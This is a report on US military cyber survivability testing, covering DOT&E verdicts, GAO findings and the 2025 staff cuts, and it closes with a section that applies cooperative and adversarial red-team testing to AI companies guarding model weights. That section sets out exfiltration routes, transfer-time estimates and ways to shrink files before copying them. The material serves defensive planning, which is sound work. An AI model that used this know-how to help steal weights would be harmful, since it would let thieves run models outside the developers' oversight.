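| JRSS, network defence | October 2020 | None by the end of fiscal 2021 | Too little evidence for a decision |

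### A health record system that failed twice

The Pentagon bought MHS GENESIS, an electronic health record, to replace several older systems. It planned for 205,000 medical staff to use the system to care for 9.4 million people. Four hospitals and clinics in Washington State switched to it in 2017. When DOT&E (2018) first reported on the system, the Joint Interoperability Test Command had completed only part of the cooperative assessment, so DOT&E postponed its verdict on survivability.

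The testers, who included a Navy red team, searched in three places. They began in November 2017 at a commercial data centre in Kansas City run by Cerner, one of the contractors. In April 2018 they examined medical devices in a laboratory, and in June they worked at Madigan Army Medical Center, where staff were using the system. This was a sensible way to divide the work, because an attacker could come in through any of the three. But the contractor upgraded the core software in April 2018, so some of the findings from Kansas City may have been out of date by September, when the red team attacked.

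DOT&E reported that the system was not survivable and that testers had successfully attacked it three times, once each as an insider, a nearsider and an outsider. The attacks probably belonged to the adversarial phase, though DOT&E did not say so outright. The outsider's success is the most worrying because it suggests that the failure didn't depend on inside help. The details are classified, so the public doesn't know whether the attackers could have copied a patient's file, changed a dose or shut down a ward's computers.

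Testers would have had trouble measuring the harm in any case, because performance was already poor. At Madigan that summer, users satisfactorily performed only 45 percent of the measured tasks before the red team's attack.

The program office then set up a working group with the contractors and the Defense Health Agency. From December 2018 to May 2019 the group carried out what it called a "get-well plan". It reported that 25 of the plan's 28 tasks were closed, though 19 of those still awaited validation. In late July 2019 the testers returned to the Kansas City data centre for another cooperative assessment. They found that the program had fixed 9 of 20 known vulnerabilities, according to DOT&E, and they also found seven new ones.

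These counts don't contradict each other, because one is of tasks and the other is of vulnerabilities. But the task list made the system look much closer to repaired than it was. DOT&E blamed the vendor's slow progress in meeting the Pentagon's security requirements and warned that patient records were at risk. Four more hospitals and clinics began using the system a month later.

In January 2020, testers searched for vulnerabilities at one of those hospitals, at Travis Air Force Base in California. That August the red team attacked the hospital and the data centre. The defenders detected the attacks and contained the attackers better this time, according to DOT&E's *DoD Healthcare Management System Modernization (DHMSM)*, from its fiscal 2020 report. But 18 of 39 vulnerabilities from earlier tests were still open, testers had found 15 new ones, and DOT&E again judged the system not survivable.

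The defenders had apparently improved more than the system. They may have learned from the 2018 attack or from the two cooperative assessments since then. The Defense Health Agency had also started a program of persistent attacks on the system, but only four days before the adversarial assessment, too late to explain much of the improvement.

The public evidence doesn't establish that unrepaired faults caused the second failure, though they are the obvious explanation. DOT&E did not report whether the red team exploited any of the 18 old vulnerabilities, or which phase uncovered the 15 new ones. The program had also installed a large software upgrade ten days before the attack, a year after the cooperative testers last searched the data centre. The upgrade may have introduced some of the new vulnerabilities.

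The Pentagon kept extending MHS GENESIS to more hospitals. In its report on fiscal 2021, DOT&E described the system as "not yet survivable" and recommended tests of the vendors' data storage. By then about 30 percent of the intended users had it, and DOT&E later reported that all major military treatment facilities were using it. Delay would also have had a drawback, since the older systems scattered each patient's history across several databases.

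DMIX, a data exchange in the same health record program, had already failed in 2017. Army testers and the Navy red team attacked Release 5 at Walter Reed, a large military hospital near Washington, about 14 weeks after the cooperative assessment there ended. DOT&E judged the release not survivable.

A family of medical applications for use in the field went through both phases in 2025. It includes a version of MHS GENESIS for hospitals that have lost their outside connection. DOT&E's *Joint Operational Medicine Information Systems (JOMIS)* gives the dates of the two assessments and of an April tabletop exercise, but the results are due in a fiscal 2026 report. The program planned to begin fielding most of the applications that year.

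DOT&E approved the plan for these cyber tests and observed them. It did not approve the final plan for the main operational test of the healthcare applications, which began in June 2025, or observe that test, because it no longer had enough staff after its restructuring.

### The F-35's support systems

Crews of the F-35 fighter use the ALIS logistics system to manage maintenance and spare parts. Its three levels are a global hub, a point of entry that passes data to and from the field, and a kit for each squadron. In 2017 the F-35's operational test team arranged both phases for version 2.0.2.4 at every level. The table, based on DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, shows who did the testing and what the red teams did not attack.

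| Level | Cooperative assessment | Adversarial assessment | What the red team missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global hub | Navy testers at Fort Worth | Marine Corps red team at Fort Worth | The classified part |
| Point of entry | 92nd Cyber Operations Squadron at Eglin Air Force Base | 57th Information Aggressor Squadron at Eglin | The classified part and some of the unclassified part |
| Squadron kit | 92nd Cyber Operations Squadron at Edwards Air Force Base | 177th Information Aggressor Squadron at Hill Air Force Base | The part that handles stealth maintenance, and an attempt to get close to the equipment |

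Most of the gaps in the adversarial assessment occurred because US Cyber Command ordered all Pentagon red teams to stop work during the last week of the planned attacks. DOT&E's article doesn't give the reason for the order.

Local commanders also restricted the test. At Hill, the unit's commander refused to let a team try to get physically close to the squadron kit. At Eglin, the commander approved a white-card version, in which the red team held a guided discussion with key staff. Such a discussion can show whether staff know the rules for entering a server room, but not whether they would challenge a stranger in a technician's uniform.

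The classified part of the global hub went through neither phase, because a change in security policy had already kept the cooperative testers out of it. The squadron kit went through the cooperative phase at Edwards and the adversarial phase at Hill, so the red team may have faced local settings and staff that the cooperative testers never saw.

These gaps would have weakened a favourable result, but DOT&E reported that the program still hadn't fixed some of the vulnerabilities from earlier tests. It repeated this finding in 2018 and 2019. The 2018 tests covered the F-35's training systems, a newer version of ALIS, and the link between ALIS and an aircraft carrier's network.

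DOT&E did not attribute the finding to either phase in any of the three years, or say whether the vulnerabilities were the same each time. A program that keeps discovering vulnerabilities will usually have some old ones still unfixed, so the repeated finding doesn't prove that nobody was making repairs. But it does mean that red teams were probably attacking systems with known vulnerabilities.

In 2019 testers also examined the laboratory that prepares the data files F-35s use to recognise threats. The 47th Cybersecurity Test Squadron carried out the cooperative assessment in March, and the 177th Information Aggressor Squadron carried out the adversarial one that year. DOT&E listed the laboratory among the parts of the F-35 program with vulnerabilities to fix, but did not publish separate results for the two phases.

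The harm from an attack that disabled ALIS would depend on how long the aircraft can operate without it. The program office put this at up to 30 days. In its reports on fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2019, DOT&E asked for a test of that claim. Even a successful test would not address the harm from stolen ALIS data, or from maintenance records altered while the system appears to be working normally.

Testing of the aircraft itself has gone slowly. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that the test team held three of the nine cyber events it had planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because it had lost many of its cyber testers. The program office's funding priorities also limited testing. DOT&E wrote that the program had fixed many cyber deficiencies but that the year's tests had revealed more. It did not say whether those tests were cooperative or adversarial.

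The only F-35s available for cyber tests were permanently grounded, and engineers also needed them to develop software, so testers had to avoid anything too disruptive. The program has since set aside a retired test aircraft for cyber testing. DOT&E also wants the F-35's combat simulator to reproduce the effects of cyberattacks, which would let testers safely see what a pilot does when a system fails during a fight.

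### Personnel, pay and accounting

IPPS-A, the Army's new personnel system, has been through a fuller cycle of searching for vulnerabilities, attacking the system and repairing it. It currently handles personnel records, and mistakes in those records can affect soldiers' pay. The Army eventually wants it to run payroll too.

The Army Test and Evaluation Command held the cooperative assessment of Release 2 in August 2018. The adversarial assessment followed early in 2019, while the Pennsylvania Army National Guard was using the system in an operational test. DOT&E judged the release survivable against "a limited outsider cyber threat" and more secure than Release 1. Its public finding doesn't cover insiders, who are an obvious danger to a system that holds soldiers' personal details and may one day handle their pay.

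DOT&E praised the program's preparation for the operational test. The program office had spent an extra three months on its own testing because the software wasn't ready, and it kept changing the software after the operational test began. Making changes during a test gets faults fixed quickly, but it makes the result harder to interpret unless testers record which version the red team attacked.

Release 3 was for the whole Army. Its cooperative assessment in summer 2022 produced no high-risk findings, and security had improved since Release 2, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Personnel and Pay System*, from its report on fiscal 2022. DOT&E still did not give its verdict, pending the adversarial assessment, which it later reported had taken place in May 2023.

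The Army had planned to decide on a limited deployment after the first part of the operational test, which included only the cooperative assessment. The adversarial assessment would come in the second part, which would test the deployed version. Officials would therefore decide whether to deploy the software knowing its weaknesses but not how well its defenders could handle an attack. The absence of high-risk findings makes the plan easier to justify.

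In its report on fiscal 2024, DOT&E wrote that testers had collected adequate cyber data from both phases and that the program office was working on the findings, which are classified. DOT&E did not say which phase the findings came from or how serious they were, so the report does not establish whether the red team found something serious that the cooperative testers had missed. The findings could be lower-risk faults from 2022.

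The Threat Systems Management Office, an Army organisation that imitates enemy threats, then checked the repairs by running the cyber part of a retest in fiscal 2025. DOT&E reported that the earlier cyber findings "have been remediated". That is better evidence than the program office's own word, but it is narrower than a new adversarial assessment because it does not establish that the defenders could cope with a different attack, only that the old faults are gone.

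DOT&E had expected to assess the survivability of Release 3 in late fiscal 2025. In the published article, it rated the release effective and suitable for most personnel tasks, but on survivability it reported only the successful repairs. It had removed the program from its oversight list in July 2025, saying the testing needed for formal decisions was complete. DOT&E recommended further operational tests until the Army finishes the payroll software, but because the program is off the list, it can no longer require its approval of the test plans.

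The Air Force's accounting system, DEAMS, went longer without a new verdict. In fiscal 2020 DOT&E urged the program to address vulnerabilities that posed a high risk to its missions. Relying on earlier tests, DOT&E later wrote that the system "remains not survivable" and recommended both a cooperative and an adversarial assessment to measure the program's progress. The program may have fixed some vulnerabilities since the earlier tests, but without a retest DOT&E had no operational evidence that the repairs were enough.

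### Command post software that withstood attack

CPCE is the software that Army commanders and their staffs use to share maps, messages and plans. In early 2024 the Army held both phases a month apart at Schofield Barracks in Hawaii, on a network designed by the 25th Infantry Division. DOT&E's *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* calls the second version survivable when trained Army cyber defenders protect it with integrated defence tools. The second version performed the same as the first against nearsiders and outsiders.

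Because this verdict depends on trained defenders, a unit with the same software can't assume it would do as well if it lacks those soldiers or hasn't given them the tools.

The test was weaker on mission effects. It took place during a training exercise, and the unit gave the test objectives a lower priority than its training. As a result, DOT&E wrote, the testing "captured limited mission effects that stemmed from cyber compromises". The attacks may have done more harm than the testers recorded. The wording also implies that the red team did compromise something, despite the favourable verdict.

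DOT&E still considered the test adequate to assess cyber survivability. It gave its full explanation in a classified report in July 2024, so outsiders can't check how much of the assessment was based on measured performance and how much on expert judgement. The public article also doesn't describe the cooperative findings or any repairs.

DOT&E asked the Army to give test objectives more weight in future exercises. Testers like exercises because they provide a real unit on a busy network at little extra cost. But a commander who has gathered hundreds of soldiers to practise for war has good reasons not to interrupt the training so testers can take measurements.

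### A network defence that never faced the second phase

The Pentagon bought the Joint Regional Security Stacks (JRSS) to protect its other systems. Each stack is a set of equipment racks with firewalls, intrusion detection and other tools. The stacks were meant to replace the separate defences at each base with shared regional ones, and by late 2019, 13 were operating on the Pentagon's main unclassified network.

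Testers of a defensive system have to find out whether it helps defenders stop attacks on the networks behind it, and whether an attacker could break into the system itself. The Pentagon collected a lot of evidence on the first question and very little on the second.

In March 2019, a red team began infiltrating military networks behind the Joint Regional Security Stacks (JRSS). It had four months to establish itself before an operational assessment in July, when testers observed how the services' defenders coped. DOT&E reported that preliminary results showed JRSS "continues to perform poorly" against realistic attacks. DOT&E's assessments had reached similar conclusions since 2016.

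The people using the stacks were a large part of the problem. Some did not know how to use all the tools, and new users wanted better training in configuring them. The Pentagon had treated the stacks as a routine equipment replacement and had not paid for the staff and training that a major new program normally gets. DOT&E did not publish how many attacks defenders missed or how long they took to respond, so the public can't separate the effect of poor training from that of poor tools.

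These assessments were separate from the two official phases. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2019 report that testers had never done a cooperative or adversarial assessment of the stacks' own components, and that both were needed to determine how secure the stacks were. The Joint Interoperability Test Command planned to do both in fiscal 2020. According to DOT&E, delays in funding and travel approval postponed the cooperative assessment in February, and pandemic travel restrictions stopped it again in July.

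The cooperative assessment finally took place in October 2020, on selected stacks. DOT&E's *Joint Regional Security Stack (JRSS)*, from its report on fiscal 2021, describes it as adequate to help the program office improve security but not to support a decision. The adversarial assessment had still not taken place, because no red team was available and the program was about to move to a new system for monitoring security events. A shortage of red teams had already disrupted testing in early 2019, when testers had to turn a planned operational assessment into a rehearsal.

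The program office could use the cooperative findings to fix the faults testers had listed, but the findings did not show whether defenders would notice an intruder inside a stack, how quickly they could remove one, or what the bases behind it would lose in the meantime. These gaps are serious because the equipment is shared. An intruder who controlled a regional stack might be able to watch or block the traffic of many bases, whereas one who controlled a base's own firewall would threaten that base.

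Testing had more influence on the version for the Pentagon's secret network. In February 2020, a DOT&E team and a red team examined four stacks that were installed but not yet carrying users' traffic. The poor results contributed to the program office's decision to shut the stacks down, which was much easier to do before anyone depended on them. On the unclassified network, the services kept moving users behind the stacks against DOT&E's recommendation, because good test results were not a condition for the move.

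In July 2021 the Pentagon's chief information officer decided not to use the stacks on the secret network and to retire the others within five years. DOT&E still wanted an adversarial assessment that included the new monitoring system. This was reasonable, since the stacks might be protecting military networks for most of those five years.

US Cyber Command's own systems for planning and conducting cyber operations have a similar gap. Testers examined the cyber resilience of some components in fiscal 2025, but nobody ran an operational test of the systems as a whole, according to DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*. DOT&E therefore had too little data to judge whether the command could continue its missions during a cyberattack.

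## What the results show across programs

According to DOT&E's annual report, the office judged six of 12 systems survivable in fiscal 2025, two partly survivable and four not survivable. From fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2024, it judged 40 of 132 systems survivable, or less than a third. The higher share in fiscal 2025 is weak evidence of progress because it covers so few systems.

A survivability verdict can also cover missiles, jamming and chemical weapons, so these are not pass rates for cyber tests alone. DOT&E attributed the fiscal 2025 shortfalls mainly to cyber weaknesses, perhaps partly because testers test against cyberattacks more often than against electromagnetic, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

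### Why half of 12 is weak evidence of improvement

DOT&E also judges whether a system is effective (able to carry out its missions) and suitable (reliable, usable and maintainable enough for service). The table compares all three verdicts. The ranges are approximate 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from DOT&E's counts.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Range | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
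| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 25–75% | 40 of 132 (30%) | 23–39% |
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 15–65% | 89 of 167 (53%) | 46–61% |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 8–50% | 77 of 159 (48%) | 41–56% |

With 12 systems, the underlying survival rate in fiscal 2025 could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent, which includes most of the range for the earlier years. If the true rate had stayed at 30 percent, chance alone would produce six or more survivable systems out of 12 about one year in eight. If two of the six had failed, the rate would have been 33 percent, which would not have looked like a change.

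DOT&E would need about 70 new verdicts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 30 to 50 percent. At its recent pace, issuing that many would take five or six years.

The other two rates fell. Treating the survivability figure as proof that systems are getting more secure would also mean accepting that they are getting less effective and less reliable, because the evidence is of similar quality.

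These calculations treat the systems as a random sample, which they are not. DOT&E reports on whichever programs reach the right stage each year, and some kinds of system are probably easier to defend than others. Suppose 60 percent of business systems and 20 percent of weapons survive. In a year with 5 business systems and 15 weapons, 6 of the 20 would survive, or 30 percent. In a year with 15 business systems and 5 weapons, 10 would survive, or 50 percent, even though neither group had improved.

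DOT&E had too little data to judge at least one of the three qualities in 10 of the 28 system evaluations it published in fiscal 2025, often because the military had begun using the system early. If rushed programs also tend to have weaker defences, the published verdicts are somewhat too favourable. The earlier years may have had the same problem, so it isn't clear which way this would skew the comparison.

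The totals don't separate the two phases of cyber testing either.

### What GAO found in 2018

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the most detailed public account of these tests, draws on test reports for selected weapons from 2012 to 2017, a period that began before DOT&E created the two phases. GAO also interviewed all the military test organisations, the NSA and officials from nine major programs. It chose the nine to represent every service and several kinds of warfare, so the interviews can't support statistics about programs in general. GAO did not name the systems because it wanted to keep the report unclassified.

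GAO concluded that nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had vulnerabilities that could compromise the mission. In one test, a two-person team needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several systems used commercial or open-source software with the default passwords still in place, so testers could look them up on the internet.

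These times are not very informative. A Pentagon test official told GAO that an attacker with months or years to work would not care whether a password took hours or days to break. GAO agreed that the nine seconds did not measure the system's overall security and used the example only to show how easily the team got in.

Once inside, teams could often move through a system and give themselves more privileges. One took over the operators' terminals and watched their screens in real time. Another downloaded 100 gigabytes of data, and a third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Some systems had the usual safeguards, but they were badly implemented. One system limited users to the access appropriate to their roles but did not encrypt internal communications, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password as it crossed the network.

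Program offices already knew about some of these faults. One had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control again. Officials said they had found a solution but that contractor error had kept it from being put in place. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

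A program may have good reasons to delay a repair. Officials from one program told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days, but that fully testing one could take months because the system was so complex. Some weapons can be updated only when they return to particular locations. But the system still operates with a known weakness until the program repairs it.

Defenders often missed the attacks. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone detecting it, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. In several tests, the system's logs had recorded the intrusion, but the operators had not read them. Elsewhere, an intrusion detection system correctly raised an alarm, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When one team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because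 the system often crashed.

Even a warning did not always help. In one case, the operators spotted the intruders and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to restore the system. Most of these failures would have appeared only in an adversarial test.

GAO warned that each of its examples was unique to one system. The examples show how a test can go wrong for the defenders, but the report's general conclusions are better evidence of how common such problems were. Programs may also have fixed some of the faults after testing, before the systems went into service.

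The tests may also have made the systems look better than they were. Testers usually imitated attackers of low to moderate skill, and they generally left out industrial control systems and devices that don't use internet connections. One team had only 41 hours with its system. Some program officials complained that testers had more information than a real attacker would, but the test organisations and the NSA rejected this objection.

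GAO concluded that nearly all programs had mission-critical vulnerabilities, while DOT&E judged that 30 percent of systems were survivable. Both findings can be true because they cover different systems and mostly different years. They also measure different things, since a system with a dangerous flaw can still support its mission if the program repairs the flaw in time or the defenders contain the attack.

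A GAO follow-up on five weapon programs found better security measures than in 2018, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon struggles to add cybersecurity to weapon contracts, watchdog finds* (2021). But three of the five awarded contracts without cyber requirements, which may make it hard to get contractors to fix what testers find. Only the Air Force had broad guidance on writing such requirements, so GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps produce their own. The Pentagon agreed but wanted to merge the Marine Corps recommendation with the Navy's. Five programs are too few to establish a trend, and GAO's later work on weapons testing is about the testers.

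### Attacks on whole commands

DOT&E has also assessed military exercises since fiscal 2003. In these exercises, its Cyber Assessment Program sends red teams against the networks of a combatant command or a military service, which may depend on hundreds of systems. The results don't show whether any particular system is secure, so DOT&E doesn't include them in its count of survivable systems.

The program grew from 54 events in fiscal 2018, listed in DOT&E's *FY18 Cybersecurity*, to 72 in the fiscal 2025 list. But only 16 of those 72 assessed mission effects during exercises. The others included nine attempts to get into buildings, six long-running red-team operations and 12 cooperative events, some of them purple-team tests or tabletop exercises.

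In fiscal 2023 the program assessed nine combatant commands and four services. DOT&E reported that the outer defences were effective at most of them, but that defences against attackers already inside the perimeter were often lacking. Red teams that got inside generally succeeded, and this harmed the command's mission. DOT&E considered this a serious weakness because a persistent attacker is very likely to get through any perimeter eventually.

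Several commands had improved their outer defences and their ability to detect and respond to attacks, and they stopped the red team short of its objectives more often than in earlier years. Local defenders with better training and resources tended to do better. DOT&E puts the details in classified reports and publicly uses words such as "most" and "generally" instead of success rates, so the public can't calculate how much anything changed.

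DOT&E also reported that commands almost always do better in later assessments. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the survivability totals because it compares each command with itself, which avoids the problem of a changing mix of systems. But by then these commands have received DOT&E's advice on improving their defences. Their progress suggests that repeated testing helps the commands that go through it, but doesn't establish that the rest of the military is improving. DOT&E is also judging the benefits of its own program.

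According to DOT&E, red teams were finding it harder by fiscal 2025 to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, the red teams may have weakened, or both. The teams had lost many experienced members by 2023, and DOT&E still wanted more resources for them. To tell these explanations apart, DOT&E could have a team of known skill use the same methods against several networks each year, though defenders would eventually learn to recognise the methods.

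Some of the improvements that year had clearer causes. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them, which DOT&E attributed to specialist defenders on board and the instructions those defenders handed out before each assessment. The increase is a good sign because the red team's attacks were real events that crews should have reported. But the advance instructions probably made the crews more alert than usual.

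Communication between organisations was still a problem. DOT&E found gaps in how ships reported incidents, how the services shared intelligence about attackers, and how commanders sent specialist teams to help. Testing a single system may not reveal these gaps, because the people who need a warning may work for an organisation outside the test.

The program also influenced some decisions. The Air Force asked DOT&E to assess the risks of a new computing service before extending it from the first few bases to the whole department. The commander responsible used the results when he approved the expansion. DOT&E gave six reports to the developers of the Joint Fires Network, which shares targeting data, so they could fix problems early.

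The Cyber Assessment Program was still active when the fiscal 2025 report came out in March 2026. The report has a full chapter on the program, with plans for fiscal 2026 that include work on the Space Force, missile defence and the networks that control nuclear weapons. DOT&E's entry on US Cyber Command's systems also describes the program as a continuing partner. The report's opening pages leave it out of a list of six programs that a Pentagon directive assigns to DOT&E, most likely because its mandate comes from Congress and not from the directive. DOT&E may not have enough staff to carry out the fiscal 2026 plans.

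### How much testing lies behind the verdicts

The survivability verdicts depend on the quality of the tests behind them. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rated the testing in 26 system evaluations as adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, so 38 percent of the evaluations relied on testing that was not fully adequate. These ratings cover operational and live fire testing as a whole, so DOT&E could have marked a test down for reasons unrelated to cyber.

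Some of the reasons directly affect cyber results. Programs fielded systems before any operational testing, or tested a version that differed from the one in service. DOT&E also recorded tests in which some networks or subsystems were off-limits to the cyber team.

DOT&E didn't publish a list matching adequacy ratings to survivability verdicts. If all 12 verdicts came from the 26 rated evaluations, between zero and ten of them could rest on testing that was less than fully adequate. Gaps in a test cast more doubt on a favourable verdict than on an unfavourable one.

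The proportions were similar in the previous nine years, so a drop in the quality of testing probably doesn't explain why more systems passed in fiscal 2025. The proportions also don't show an improvement in testing that would make the higher figure more trustworthy.

Many of the limitations were visible before the tests began. DOT&E approved 87 individual test plans and 28 overall test strategies or master plans that year, and rejected one of each. It often attached conditions to its approval, commonly because the plan for testing survivability didn't cover all the connected systems or all the relevant threats, including cyber threats. The conditions give a program a chance to fix its plan, but someone has to check that it does.

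### The 2025 cuts at DOT&E

In late May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E, the office that makes these checks. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the reorganisation cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and its budget by almost 80 percent.

In his order, Hegseth described some of the office's work as "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and said an internal review had found that DOT&E slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The argument is reasonable, since the services have their own independent test agencies and DOT&E's reviews take time, which can also hurt soldiers waiting for useful weapons.

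Former senior defense officials told the magazine that the cuts might speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. The test agencies belong to the services that want the weapons, while DOT&E reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, POGO linked the cuts to the removal of 99 programs from the oversight list, including operational testing of the Army's new rifle.

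When DOT&E reviewed its oversight list in fiscal 2025, it merged some entries and kept others only for live fire testing, so a shorter list does not always mean that it dropped a program. The list still had 173 systems at the end of September 2025. Live fire oversight doesn't necessarily include cyber. For one Navy anti-ship missile system, DOT&E still plans to assess the warhead but will no longer assess cyber survivability, although the Navy intends to finish its own operational testing in fiscal 2027.

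The best evidence on the effects comes from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a briefing that Congress requested. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, which partly supports Hegseth's case, but had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some of their programs. GAO warned that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

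The cuts also removed DOT&E's senior civilian executives. Warren's office, citing GAO, wrote that these officials had put DOT&E on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programs. Without them, the services came to see the office as less relevant to decisions about testing. A less senior official might find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate, even when the rules support the objection.

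According to a summary by Legis1, a stoppage on a support contract disrupted staff and contractors' access to test data for about two months, and the office had fewer secure rooms for classified work. Cyber testing depends heavily on such rooms because most detailed findings are classified.

Oversight is especially thin for weapons on a faster buying route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, DOT&E's list included only 15 of about 110 active programs of this type, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them. The cuts can't fully explain this gap, because these programs fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider adding them.

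DOT&E was too short of staff to observe an August 2025 cyber assessment of the Pentagon's Microsoft-based office software. The Joint Interoperability Test Command carried out the assessment anyway, and DOT&E planned to read its report. Other tests affected by the cuts probably also continue, but with fewer outsiders present to notice if a team skips part of the network or an operator is warned in advance.

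Nobody has measured whether the cuts led to worse verdicts or less secure weapons. Congress ordered DOT&E to report on how the reorganisation affected its testing, but as of May 2026 the office had missed the deadline, according to Military Times (2026). GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the Pentagon as a whole reduced its civilian workforce by about 10 percent in 2025 without consistently analysing the impact.

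The fiscal 2025 figures can't fill this gap because that year ended only four months after the order. Fiscal 2026 is the first full year with the smaller staff, but its figures will be hard to interpret even if DOT&E publishes them. DOT&E decides whether each test was adequate, and a smaller staff could report fewer inadequate tests only because it missed their faults.

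## Using the two phases to test AI developers

A company that builds advanced AI also has a mission to carry out under attack, because it has to develop and sell its models without letting anyone steal them. A thief would want the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model outside the company's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

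*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND on which several later proposals build, explains why model weights are attractive to steal. A thief avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it. The study cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to generate a thousand word fragments with a finished model.

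According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, though RAND had already counted one or two leaks of leading models. The absence of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because the most capable attackers often stay in a network undetected for years.

### What each part would correspond to

| Part of the Pentagon's design | Counterpart at an AI company |
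|---|---|
| System under test | The computers that train, store and run the model, and the staff, suppliers and buildings around them |
| Mission | Keeping anyone from copying the weights while research and customer service continue |
| Defenders | The security team, the engineers who run the computing clusters, the cloud provider and the guards |
| Threat | A specific class of attacker, from criminals to a foreign intelligence service |
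| Program office | The company's management, which supplies the money and the engineers |
| Independent tester | A government red team or an outside firm |
| Official who approves the plan | Nobody at present, though a regulator could do it |

Planners would have to define the system under test broadly. RAND lists five settings in which a company has to protect model weights: training, research, internal use, the public-facing service, and installations run by other organisations. Planners who looked only at the public-facing service could miss a copy a researcher had made for an experiment.

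The mission has to include the company's ordinary work. A company could protect a model's weights very well by disconnecting the computers that hold them, but its researchers and customers couldn't use the model. Testers would therefore count lost research time and interrupted service as harm, just as the Pentagon's testers count the harm when defenders unplug their own server.

Companies would also need help defining the threat because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, they lack governments' access to classified intelligence about attackers. An intelligence agency could brief testers who have security clearances, much as the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies intelligence to Pentagon red teams. A company that chose the threat itself might pick an attacker it already knew how to stop.

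### A cooperative phase

In the cooperative phase, testers and the company's engineers would first find every copy of the weights, including backups and copies left over from forgotten experiments. They would then list the people and programs that can read each copy and trace how an intruder could reach them.

A list of permissions would not show every route to the weights. Suppose a researcher isn't allowed to open the weights but can submit jobs to the training cluster, and the program that runs those jobs can read everything in storage. Anyone who steals the researcher's password could submit a job that copies the weights. The engineers might know about both permissions without having considered them together.

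The testers would try the most promising routes on a harmless file and record each route's starting point, the skill and time it required, and whether the company's logs captured the attempt. They would also measure how fast data can leave the protected network, because large models take up terabytes and a slow connection gives defenders time to react. The table shows the effect of connection speed for a hypothetical model with two terabytes of weights.

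| Fastest outgoing connection | Time to copy all the weights | Share copied in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 13.5% |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 1.4% |

Defenders who need six hours to notice and stop a transfer would be too late on the fastest connection but would lose little on the slowest. RAND includes hardware that limits the outgoing rate among its measures against leading intelligence services. The limit offers less protection than the table shows, because an attacker could first shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the copying time by three quarters, but would somewhat lower the model's quality. A network limit also wouldn't stop an employee from walking out with a storage drive.

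### An adversarial phase

After the company made its repairs, a red team would attack without warning the defenders. The testers would record how far the team got before someone stopped it.

| Stage | Evidence that the red team reached it | What defenders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Foothold | It controls an employee's account or computer | Remove it before it reaches the research systems |
| Research network | It runs a program on a machine that researchers use | Cut it off from the storage |
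| Access | It opens a file protected like the weights | Block any copying |
| Copying | Part of the file has left protected storage | Stop the transfer |
| Theft | The whole file is on a computer outside the company's control | Investigate and close the route |

A detection time means little unless we also know how far the intruder had gotten. Defenders can take 30 days to find an intruder and still protect the weights if the intruder is stuck on one employee's laptop, but an alarm within an hour is too late if the intruder copied the weights in 40 minutes.

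The testers would also record any disruption the response caused. If the defenders shut down a cluster for two days because of a suspicious login, they might prevent theft of the weights but lose two days of training. Managers who have seen that happen may hesitate the next time, so it would be useful to know who could authorize the shutdown and how long the decision took.

The red team shouldn't take the real weights, because that would create another copy that someone else could steal. It could instead look for an inert stand-in, a file of the same size and format filled with random numbers. The stand-in would serve the same purpose as a white card but lose less information, since the team would still have to find the file, open it and get it out of the building or across the network.

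The result would apply to the real weights only if the company protected the stand-in file in the same way. The company could easily fail to do this, for instance by putting the stand-in on a quieter server or giving it an alarm that the real file lacks. The stand-in would also be in storage, whereas the real weights are in the memory of the machines that run the model, where an attacker might be able to read them. To test that route, the company could run a worthless model on a few machines with its normal settings.

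### Where the comparison breaks down

A military unit can restore its supply database and go back to filling orders, but a company can't get stolen weights back, because the thief can make more copies. Testers could still time how long the company took to remove the intruder and resume normal service, since a quick recovery would limit further damage.

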